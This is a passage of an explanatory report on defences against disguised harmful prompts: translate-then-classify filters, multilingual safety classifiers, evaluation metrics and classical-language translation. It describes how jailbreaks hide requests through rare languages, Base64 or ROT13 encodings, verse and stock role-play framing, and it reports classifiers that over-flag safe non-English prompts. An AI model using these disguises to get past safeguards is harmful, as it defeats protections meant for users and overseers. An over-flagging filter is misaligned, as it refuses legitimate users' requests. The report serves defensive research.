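# Translation-based and pattern-based defences against disguised harmful prompts

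## Disguised harmful requests and the filters meant to catch them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon. Many developers also add filters that check users' prompts and the models' responses. A disguised harmful request asks for forbidden content in a form that these safeguards fail to detect, such as a rare or ancient language, a poem, an encoding or a familiar role-play opening. Researchers call any prompt that gets round the safeguards a jailbreak.

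Two kinds of defence specifically target the disguise. One rewrites the text in plain modern language so that a filter can judge the underlying request, and the other looks for signs of the disguise.

### The path of a request

A user's prompt first goes through an input filter. If the filter lets it through, the prompt goes to the target model, which is the language model that the defence protects and that answers the user. An output filter then checks the target model's reply before the user sees it. Either filter can stop the process and return a stock refusal instead of a reply, though not every product has both.

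In *SoK*, a survey of these guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) add a position inside the target model, where a monitor reads internal signals while the model runs. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and a judge finds the reply harmful. A disguised prompt that passes the filter therefore doesn't count if it also confuses the target model into giving a harmless reply.

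The filter is usually a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or a reply safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a recent example, an open model from Astroware AI. The model reads only the prompt and returns a verdict, the policy that the prompt seems to break and a confidence score. The surrounding application determines whether to block the prompt, log it or send it to a person.

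Filters can provide most of a model's protection against harmful prompts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested its filters on attack prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on the developer's behalf. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the sampled prompts, and that safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. These results cover only one company's prompts and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that such layered systems are increasingly used across the industry, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

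### Why a filter misses what the model understands

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text in many languages and styles, a stage called pretraining. Safety training comes later and uses fewer, less varied examples. *Jailbroken* (2023) introduced the term mismatched generalisation for the resulting gap, in which the model can follow instructions in forms that its safety training never covered. Its example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models had learned Base64 in pretraining, probably without ever seeing a refusal in it, and they answered Base64 requests that they should have refused.

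A safety classifier has the same problem. It learns from labelled examples, which cover a limited number of languages. *CREST* (2025) trains a classifier meant for 100 languages on only 13 of them and relies on the similarity between languages for the rest. The classifier is also often a smaller model than the one it guards, because it has to read every request and a smaller model uses less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up tested at Anthropic in which a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded the larger Claude Opus 4. The target model will therefore be able to read some texts that the filter cannot.

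A filter that handles a language poorly can also be too strict. In its developers' own tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard missed 5.8% of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 8.7% in Southeast Asian ones, but it also flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The English rate for safe prompts is uncertain because *HaloGuard 1.0* gives it as 4.3% in the text and 22.1% in its table. The developers attribute the excess flagging to thin training coverage in those Indic and Southeast Asian languages, which elsewhere lets harmful requests through.

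### Plain harmful questions in ten languages

The gap appears even when harmful requests are not disguised. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, asked six models the same 200 questions in ten languages. The questions came from HarmBench, a standard test set of harmful requests. GPT-4o, one of the six models, judged whether each answer was unsafe, and native speakers checked a sample of 100 answers in every language except Swahili. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. English, Spanish, German and Chinese are high-resource languages, which have abundant training text. Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are low-resource, and the others fall in between.

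| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| German | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| Turkish | 6.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 12.5 | 46.5 | 28.0 |
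| Korean | 5.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 |
| Bengali | 8.0 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| Telugu | 4.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 23 of the 200 questions unsafely in English and 95 in Telugu. The other three open models showed a similar rise. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 12 unsafe answers in English and 5 in Telugu. That difference is too small to prove that it is safer in Telugu, but there is no sign of the sharp decline in safety seen in the open models. Results were similar on AdvBench, a second set of 520 questions. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.6% in English to 51.2% in Telugu, while Sonnet 4's stayed below 2% in every language.

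These figures describe the target model's own refusals, with no filter in front of it, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. They may also understate the risk for some models. Atil and colleagues did not count invalid answers as unsafe, so a model that barely understands a language can look safe in it. That might be why Qwen2.5-7B scored only 17.0% in Swahili. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

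A more recent study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that the gap depends on the developer. The researchers tested 61 configurations (models with particular sampling settings) from five model families, again in ten languages. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61, the reverse of the usual finding, but 16 of those 22 were configurations of xAI's model, Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension does not explain the difference, since it accounted for only 2.2% of the answers that the researchers audited.

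### Four kinds of disguise

The ranking of languages by safety changes when an attacker adds a trick to the question. Atil and colleagues also tested two published jailbreak methods and found that Telugu, the third least safe of ten languages for plain questions, was the safest under both. They tentatively suggest that a model must know a language well to follow a trick in it.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across attacks in *SoK*, another survey that includes its own tests. For 20.3% of prompts, models run on the researchers' own machines gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the attacker's rewritten version. The share was 4.2% for commercial models accessed through an interface. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to understand. A disguise can therefore have a low success rate because the model is weak rather than safe,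 and stronger models may lose that accidental protection.

Hong and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's technique. Sorting them by what hides the meaning is more useful to a defender, because that determines what could recover it. This gives four kinds of disguise.

A user can disguise a harmful request by writing it in a language the filter wasn't trained on, such as Telugu or Latin. The request is still grammatical and complete, and anyone who reads the language would understand it immediately. Translating it well removes the disguise, but a poor translation can also lose the harmful meaning.

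An encoding hides a text's meaning by changing its characters according to a reversible rule, such as Base64 or ROT13 (which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet). Hong and colleagues group encodings with translation, but the difference matters for defence because a program that identifies the encoding can recover the original text exactly, whereas a translator always has to choose between possible translations.

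Literary style is harder to undo, because a request can be hard to spot even when its words are ordinary modern English. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) attributes the success of literary jailbreaks to the combination of a style far from typical training text and softer, often metaphorical words in place of explicit ones. No single poetic device was necessary. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which presents a set of test requests in literary and philosophical styles, points out that current safety benchmarks consist mostly of very explicit requests. A high refusal rate on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests written in verse.

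Stock framing changes the apparent purpose of a request by surrounding it with a fictional scene, an assigned character or a claim of academic research. The request itself may still be stated openly. Attackers reuse framings that work, so the same wording appears in many prompts. Such a recurring framing is a template pattern.

Real prompts mix kinds of disguise. For example, an archaic text may come with modern explanatory notes. This combination, called an annotation pattern, uses both language and framing.

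### Rewriting the text or recognising its form

The rewriting defences try to recover a prompt's meaning and then judge it. In the simplest, translate-then-classify, a translator turns the prompt into English or another high-resource language, and a safety classifier reads the translation. For encoded prompts, a decoder replaces the translator. Other methods break up the prompt's wording by paraphrasing it or by translating it into another language and back (round-trip translation). The backtranslation defence, which despite its name involves no second language, infers from the model's reply what request would have produced it and tests whether the model refuses that request.

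These designs differ in which model receives the rewritten text. If only the classifier receives it, the target model still gets the original prompt, so a student who asks about the metre of a Latin poem gets an answer about the Latin. If the rewritten text replaces the prompt, the target model receives the poem without its original metre.

Pattern-based defences check a prompt's form rather than its meaning. They look for the statistical traces of an encoding, the wording of a known template or the layout of an annotated text. They can be fast, need little computation and work on text that the classifier cannot interpret. Their weakness is that form does not reliably show whether a request is harmful. Most people who write verse to a chatbot want help with verse, and falsely refusing them is a problem in its own right. An adaptive attacker, one who knows of the defence and adjusts to it,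 can also change the form and keep the request.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a literary disguise is not enough to make a model respond safely. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* reports that models process poetry and prose so differently that the format is easy to identify from their attention patterns, the internal weights that link the words of a text to one another. Having this information did not make the models behave safely.

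*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can read both common encodings, such as Base64 and ROT13, and text taken from images. It advises developers to treat these filters as one layer of defence among several, because obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past them.

### Measuring a defence

Suppose a tester sends 100 disguised harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones through an input filter and a target model. The counts below are invented.

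| Requests | Total | Filter blocks | Target model refuses | Target model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Legitimate | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 970 |

If all 12 answers to the harmful requests are harmful, five measures follow:

- Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence: 12 / 100 = 12%.
- Defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that the defence stops: 80 / 100 = 80%.
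- Recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful: 80 / (80 + 30) = 73%.
- False-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks: 30 / 1,000 = 3%. Many papers call this the false positive rate.

The attack and defence success rates do not add up to 100% here because the target model refused eight requests without help. Crediting those eight refusals to the defence would raise its success rate to 88%. Recall equals the defence success rate only because this filter blocks whatever it flags. Recall does not apply to a defence that rewrites the prompt and relies on the target model to refuse, since such a defence flags nothing, although its success rate can still be measured.

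Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. With 100,000 legitimate requests instead of 1,000, the same filter would block 3,000 of them, and its precision would fall to 2.6%. HaloGuard's developers report a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 90.5% for the smaller version. Recall might be similar in a product that receives similar attacks, but precision would be similar only if harmful prompts were as common there as in the benchmarks.

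All five numbers also depend on someone's decision about what is harmful. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and attributed 51.5% to wrong labels in the benchmark, but they judged the labels by their own policy, so a sceptic may discount that figure. Hong and colleagues found that the measured attack success rate for identical replies changed when they gave the judge a different description of the request. They regard two results as directly comparable only when the target model, attack, defence, questions, judge and settings all match.

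Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier one. This rate is an average over all requests and includes correct blocks. Requests that are written in Sanskrit or ask for a sonnet are presumably a tiny part of the traffic, so a filter could block most of them without changing the rate much.

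## Translating a prompt before the safety classifier reads it

Translate-then-classify lets a developer use a safety classifier that works well only in English to filter prompts in many languages. How well this works depends largely on whether the translation preserves what made the prompt harmful.

### From prompt to label

A filter of this kind works in five steps:

1. A language detector identifies the language of the prompt.
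2. A router sends English text straight to the classifier and all other text to the translator.
3. The translator produces an English version.
4. The safety classifier judges the English version.
5. The filter returns a label, safe or unsafe. If the label is safe, the target model receives the original prompt, not the translation.

An early mistake affects every later step. If the detector mistakes another language for English, the prompt skips the translator and reaches the classifier in a language it may handle poorly. A mistranslation is harder to notice because the classifier receives ordinary English with no sign that the meaning has changed. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a published set of test prompts, where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in another language. If the classifier labels "warm a car" safe, the label is correct for the text it received, but the filter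 has still failed.

### How X-Guard works

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) describe a complete system of this kind, which they built at the University of New Haven and released publicly. It combines a translator for 132 languages with a classifier. The classifier has 3 billion of the system's 3.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

Upadhayay and Behzadan built the translator from mBART-50, an open model that translates about 50 languages into English. They suspected that such models had been trained on little harmful text and might therefore translate it badly. To fix this, they used a language model without safety restrictions to answer prompts from two safety benchmarks. They then used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 of these answers into 132 languages, producing 5 million pairs of foreign and English text, and fine-tuned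 mBART-50 on part of this collection.

The table compares the translator's output with reference translations. The "old" languages are the ones mBART-50 already covered, and the "new" languages are the ones the fine-tuning added. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the reference, and chrF does the same for character sequences. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the edits needed to make the output match the reference, per 100 reference words, so a lower score is better.

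| Measure | Old languages, before | Old languages, after | New languages, before | New languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22.56 | 39.72 | 3.62 | 19.07 |
| chrF | 40.09 | 56.61 | 15.01 | 39.23 |
| TER | 415.64 | 373.30 | 1206.21 | 342.92 |

Fine-tuning helped the new languages most, but their BLEU score is still less than half that of the old ones. The TER scores above 100 are also strange, since they mean that the output needs more edits than the reference has words. This usually happens when the output is far too long. The translator may sometimes have produced long stretches of unwanted text, and a few very bad cases would be enough to raise the average this much.

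X-Guard's classifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its training labels came from a jury of AI models, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. The classifier first writes an assessment of the text, then gives its label and names any policy category the text violates. This lets a developer see the stated reason for a block, although generating it takes longer than returning a label alone.

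### Accuracy in English and in 132 languages

For the main test, Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 answers from the unrestricted model, labelled them with the jury and translated them into the other languages. X-Guard's label matched the jury's for 97.20% of the English texts but only 70.38% of about 65,000 texts across 132 languages. The share of unsafe texts it caught fell from 96% in English to 65% in the other languages, and the share of safe texts it wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 23%.

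These texts are replies, so the test is closer to output filtering than to input filtering. Prompts may be harder to translate, because many are only a sentence long and one wrong word can change the whole request. The English score may also overstate X-Guard's performance, since a jury of AI models labelled both its training and test data. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 92.40% on the same English texts without that advantage.

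### Estimating how many translations succeed

The drop from 97% to 70% gives a rough idea of how often the translation worked. Let t be the share of texts translated faithfully, meaning well enough for the classifier to judge them as accurately as the English originals. Then:

accuracy = t × (accuracy on faithful translations) + (1 − t) × (accuracy on failed ones)

Suppose that X-Guard is right about 97.20% of faithful translations and is only guessing on failed ones, so that it gets 50% of those right:

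70.38 = 97.20t + 50(1 − t)

t = 20.38 / 47.20 = 43%

On these assumptions, fewer than half of the texts kept their meaning. This is an estimate from published totals, and nobody has measured t directly.

The 50% figure is reasonable because the test set is nearly balanced, with 29,473 safe texts (45%) and 35,613 unsafe ones (55%). If the classifier labelled every failed translation safe, it would classify 45% of them correctly and t would be 48%. If it labelled them all unsafe, t would be 37%.

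The separate results for safe and unsafe texts are another check, which doesn't depend on the balance of the test set. They fit a t of about 44% and a classifier that flags about 40% of failed translations, whether or not the original was harmful.

The weakest assumption is that a translation either succeeds or fails completely. A poor translation can still contain a few telling words. If the classifier judged 60% of the failed translations correctly, t would be only 28%. The test texts were also translated twice, out of English to create the test and back into English inside X-Guard. A real prompt needs only one translation, which should help. But real users write slang and mention local things that rarely appear in machine-translated text, and Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that X-Guard handles these poorly.

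X-Guard's accuracy also varied widely between languages. It named exactly the right policy categories for 54.3% of the English texts and 53.1% of the Chinese ones, so translation from Chinese barely reduced its accuracy. The figure fell to 47.8% for Bengali, 20.6% for Kinyarwanda and 11.7% for Bambara, a West African language. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low safety scores of several languages to specific translation failures. They think that adding so many languages to one small translator, with limited training data for each, probably made the translator worse overall.

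### Where direct classification does better

Llama Guard 3 reads a text in its original language. Meta supports it in English and seven other languages, and Upadhayay and Behzadan compared it with X-Guard in all eight. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to each language. The first estimates the share of texts that X-Guard translated faithfully, and the second gives the share it would need to translate faithfully to match Llama Guard 3. All figures are percentages.

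| Language | X-Guard accuracy | Llama Guard 3 8B accuracy | Estimated t | t needed to equal Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.40 | 87.20 | 43 | 79 |
| Spanish | 70.80 | 80.60 | 44 | 65 |
| Italian | 73.09 | 80.40 | 49 | 64 |
| Portuguese | 81.56 | 80.20 | 67 | 64 |
| German | 82.77 | 79.00 | 69 | 61 |
| Thai | 80.96 | 75.00 | 66 | 53 |
| Hindi | 84.97 | 72.80 | 74 | 48 |

X-Guard did clearly better than Llama Guard in Hindi and Thai, and somewhat better in German. Llama Guard did better in French, Spanish and Italian. With only about 500 texts per language, the difference in Portuguese is too small to tell which did better.

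X-Guard did worst in French and Spanish, which is odd because both have abundant training text and mBART-50 could already translate all seven languages. A fault in this particular translator therefore seems more likely than a lack of data, and a better translator might fix the problem. The method can do well when the translation works. In Hindi, X-Guard beat a classifier more than twice its size by 12 points.

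Llama Guard's accuracy also fell from 92.40% in English to between 72.80% and 87.20% in other languages. Imperfect translation can therefore still be useful, and developers can tolerate more failed translations in languages where the classifier is less accurate on the original prompt.

### Prompts that mix languages

A translator normally takes text in one language, so it can fail on a prompt that mixes several. X-Guard's language detector checks for one known kind of mixed-language prompt, and when it detects such a prompt, the translator handles each part separately.

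Upadhayay and Behzadan tested this on 100 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, that mixed Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 8B 62%. The 21-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 100 prompts. However, X-Guard's developers built its detector for exactly this kind of prompt, and Meta doesn't officially support Llama Guard in any of the five languages. The test is weak evidence about other ways of mixing languages.

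A classifier can also handle such prompts without a translator. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, tested several classifiers on the same kind of mixed-language prompt, using requests from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100, fell from 77.1 on the ordinary prompts to 8.7 on the mixed ones. The score of their own multilingual classifier, MrGuard, fell only from 96.5 to 92.4.

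Llama Guard's F1 of 8.7 on MultiJail and the 62% in X-Guard's test measure different things. When half the prompts are safe, a classifier that flags nothing is still right half the time. MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts, so an F1 of 8.7 means that Llama Guard caught roughly 5% of them. It did much better on prompts that switch languages within a single request, scoring only 3.6 points below its English score.

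### Training the classifier on many languages

MrGuard is an example of the main alternative, in which developers train the classifier itself to handle many languages. They still use translation, but mostly to create training examples, so they have time to check the translations and throw out bad ones. A live filter can't easily do this while a user waits.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to translate the English prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. They then had it label the safety of each translation again and discarded any whose label had changed. GPT-4o-mini also wrote harder versions that contained slang and references to local places or food. The researchers translated these back into English to measure how much their meaning had changed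 from the original, and left the ones that had changed most until the end of training.

The five benchmarks used to test MrGuard included languages absent from its safety training, such as French, Hindi and Swahili. Its F1 score was at most about 4 points lower in these languages than in the five used for that training. The base model's pretraining data probably included the new languages, so the result may not hold for languages that are rare in that data.

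MrGuard writes out its reasoning before giving a label, and the researchers rewarded it for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Without that reward, it reasoned mostly in English and its accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it can do something like translation by itself.

The classifier in *CREST* is much smaller, at about half a billion parameters. Its developers, at the security company Repello AI, sorted all 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then took one or two well-resourced languages from each group to get 13 training languages. The larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages it was not trained on. For two low-resource Indian languages, Assamese and Sindhi, training on Hindi worked about as well as training on the language itself.

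Ant Group's classifiers, described in *SingGuard* (2026), cover text and images. The developers used translation to extend their Chinese and English training data. Because translation can weaken harmful intent, they checked every translated example again and removed those whose meaning had drifted. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 88.7 on two multilingual prompt sets.

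All three projects report much smaller losses between languages than X-Guard's 27 points. The tests may explain part of that difference. MultiJail and several of the benchmarks in *CREST* contain only or almost only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect or nearly perfect score on them. HaloGuard flags too many safe Indic prompts, which shows that overflagging is a real risk for multilingual classifiers. *CREST* reports an F1 of only 69.8 for its larger version on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous.

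Machine-translated tests are another problem. *CREST* criticises X-Guard and MrGuard for relying on translated or synthetic data, but its developers used machine translation for all their non-English training data and their main non-English tests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test set that reflects local norms and was not made by translation, the larger version's F1 was only 56.8, a gap the developers acknowledge.

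*SingGuard* reports a similar drop for some other classifiers. Qwen3Guard-8B, in its more permissive setting, scored 84.1 on a set of the same prompts in many languages, but 52.0 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic text collected in different languages. WildGuard, trained only on English, fell from 76.9 to 55.2. The two sets also differ in subject matter, so language can't account for the whole drop. SingGuard's largest version scored 89.4 on RTP-LX, which suggests that the problem is not inherent in direct classification.

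### Why safety falls in some languages

Yang and colleagues' results allow a fairly close comparison of training methods because three of their classifiers started from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives each classifier's F1 score on the English prompts in MultiJail and its average over the languages tested.

| Classifier | Languages in safety training | Writes out its reasoning | English | Average over languages |
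|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | English | No | 86.7 | 36.0 |
| GuardReasoner | English | Yes | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| MrGuard | Five languages | Yes | 98.2 | 96.5 |

Aegis 2.0 and MrGuard used the same English training set, but Aegis 2.0 lost about 51 points outside English, while MrGuard lost fewer than 2. GuardReasoner lost 10. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how developers train the classifier, because the underlying model could evidently support much better judgments in these languages. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of multilingual data, since GuardReasoner also trained on about four times as many English examples as the other two.

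Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in more detail. They studied refusals by target models and not the labels of separate classifiers, so their findings apply to classifiers only by analogy. They collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts and analysed them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the pupil is a target model and a safe answer counts as correct:

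P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for a particular language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- τ is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
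- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The term τ is the most useful here because it identifies prompts that become unusually hard in one language. Even after allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Many of the worst cases concerned theft, property crime and weapons, while prompts on abstract topics such as discrimination were less affected. Earlier research found that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones, which may partly explain the difference.

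Differences in translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers checked 945 of the MultiJail translations and found notable problems in only 11%. When nearly all translations are good, their quality can't explain much of the variation. X-Guard's translator appears to have failed far more often, which may explain why the X-Guard results seem to contradict this finding.

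The few bad translations did matter. The average τ was 0.58 for translations the speakers rated poor or unintelligible and 0.13 for those they rated good. The 50 most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. A filter that translates every prompt would produce such errors more often if its translator were worse than MultiJail's.

Even a correct translation can change how harmful a request seems. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some contained references specific to one country. Others kept their literal meaning but seemed less threatening, or more formal or casual, to a speaker of the other language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are. If they are common, a better translator would fix only part of the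 problem, because a classifier trained on English examples might still misjudge an accurate translation.

### The same text with and without translation

The best way to compare the two approaches is to test one classifier on the same texts with and without translation. *CREST* includes a small comparison like this, using IndicSafe, a collection of safety examples from India. The larger classifier's F1 rose from 81.8 on the original texts to 84.9 on English translations, and the smaller one's rose from 80.5 to 83.7. Translation helped both by only about 3 points, though their developers had designed them to work without it.

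Atil and colleagues found the opposite when they used GPT-4o to judge whether models' replies were safe. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4o was more accurate with the original text than with an English translation, so they left out the translation step. They give no figures, and judging a reply differs from filtering a prompt. Still, the result makes sense because GPT-4o is far larger than the classifiers in *CREST* and reads many languages well, so translation adds little and can introduce mistakes.

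Developers can make a different choice for each language. A router that already separates English from other languages could also send French straight to a multilingual classifier and Hindi through the translator. Using the better of X-Guard and Llama Guard for each of the seven languages above would have given an average accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 77.8% for X-Guard alone and 79.3% for Llama Guard alone. The 82.6% figure is slightly optimistic because the same test was used to choose the better system for each language and to measure its accuracy. A developer would need to choose using one set of prompts and check the choice on another, preferably one written in each language by its speakers.

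## Classical languages and verse: what translation recovers

A safety classifier can miss the meaning of a harmful request in a classical language for two reasons. The classifier may be unable to process the language, which translation into English solves. The request may also be figurative, and a literal translation preserves the figure of speech. Unfamiliar language is the easier problem because today's language models handle Latin and classical Chinese better than many living languages.

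### Languages that models read but safety training omits

Classical Chinese was the written language of government, philosophy and literature in East Asia for more than two thousand years. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) notes that models translate it and Latin surprisingly well. This is probably because pretraining happened to include old texts alongside their translations. For Classical Chinese, models can also draw on modern Chinese. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that models have improved strikingly in Latin and ancient Greek, though they have struggled with many languages that have little training text.

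Safety training covers far fewer languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. The four multilingual benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues describe each cover 5 to 12 languages. Even a language that is included may be poorly covered. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims about a whole collection often failed for a single language. The gaps only partly matched the amount of text available in each language.

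None of these works counts classical languages, but few safety datasets probably include Sanskrit. A model that reads classical Chinese well also lacks the accidental protection that comes from misreading a harmful request.

### How accurate the translations are

The best evidence on recent models comes from ancient Greek. Zainaldin and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translate 20 passages by Galen, a physician of the second century, and specialists graded the 60 results without knowing which model had produced them. The passages were about 215 words long. Half came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that had none. The graders counted errors by severity and calculated a score out of 100:

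score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

The theoretical work averaged 95.2 and the drug book 79.9. Two passages full of rare terms caused most of the difference. The other eight from the drug book scored within 4 points of the theoretical work, so those two must have averaged about 35 or less. The rarer a passage's terms, the lower it tended to score, with a correlation of −0.97.

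The models had no published English version of the drug book to remember, so the eight good results suggest that they were really translating it. Remembering existing translations can inflate scores on famous texts, and *Translation via Annotation* (2025) raises this possibility for models' high scores in translating classical Chinese into Japanese. A user's own composition has no existing translation for a model to remember.

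An average of 95 is less reassuring for safety filtering than for scholarship. By the formula above, one critical error in a 215-word passage lowers the score by about 12 points, so a translation with no other errors would score 88, which Zainaldin and colleagues count as a low pass. A reader could still follow most of Galen's argument, but in a disguised prompt the same kind of error might remove the one word that made the request harmful.

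More accurate translation also takes longer. *Don't Teach Minerva* (Torres Aguilar, 2025) compares systems that translate Latin into English. The table gives their scores, out of 100, on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. The last column gives the paper's timings for the classical and biblical texts, converted to seconds per sentence, with one sentence processed at a time.

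| System | Classical and biblical texts | 12th-century letters | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, a small translation model fine-tuned on Latin | 70.1 | 69.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8 | 71.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with NLLB's draft and similar examples | 74.3 | 75.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 10.1 |

The small model was about 15 times faster than GPT-5 and scored 3 to 6 points lower. A historian can wait ten seconds per sentence, but that is a long delay for a filter that must finish before the target model starts answering. Faster hardware would reduce the delay. The letters provided only 110 test sentences, so small differences in that column mean little.

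The evidence for Sanskrit comes from older models. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), a Sanskrit-to-English dataset and benchmark, tests commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their developers have since replaced all three.

### Errors that read like good English

Classical Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence and doesn't mark tense, so a translator has to supply both from context. Many characters have also changed meaning. In one example from Quinjica and colleagues, a translation that uses the modern sense of a character turns a man who looks "very serious" into one who looks "very colorful", and both versions are grammatical English.

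A developer could try to catch such errors with an automatic quality metric. Quinjica and colleagues tested this on 1,031 pairs of translations, where the second version differed from the first by one deliberate error. Many metrics need a human translation for comparison, which a live filter wouldn't have. The table shows the four that work without one, and whether each scored the faulty versions significantly lower on average. The two GEMBA metrics use a GPT model to judge the translation.

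| Error | XCOMET-QE | MetricX-24-QE | GEMBA-DA | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing subject | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong pronoun | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modern sense of an old word | No | No | No | No |
| Wrong rank or title | No | No | No | No |
| Wrong tense | No | No | No | No |

None of the four metrics detected when a translation used a word's modern sense in place of its old one. Such an error could easily affect a safety filter's result, while a wrong rank rarely does.

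Another possible remedy is to paraphrase the classical text in modern Chinese before translating it into a foreign language. *YRC-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on historical records of the Yellow River. Paraphrases by human experts raised the COMET scores of three larger models by 2 to 4 points. When the models wrote their own paraphrases, the gain was only 1 to 1.5 points, and the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 71 to 63. A model that misreads the original carries the mistake into the final translation. These figures need some caution because the paper names different models in its text and its results. A filter would normally have only the machine's paraphrase. A user might paste in an annotated edition, but its notes can be part of a disguise.

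### The hare and the tree stump

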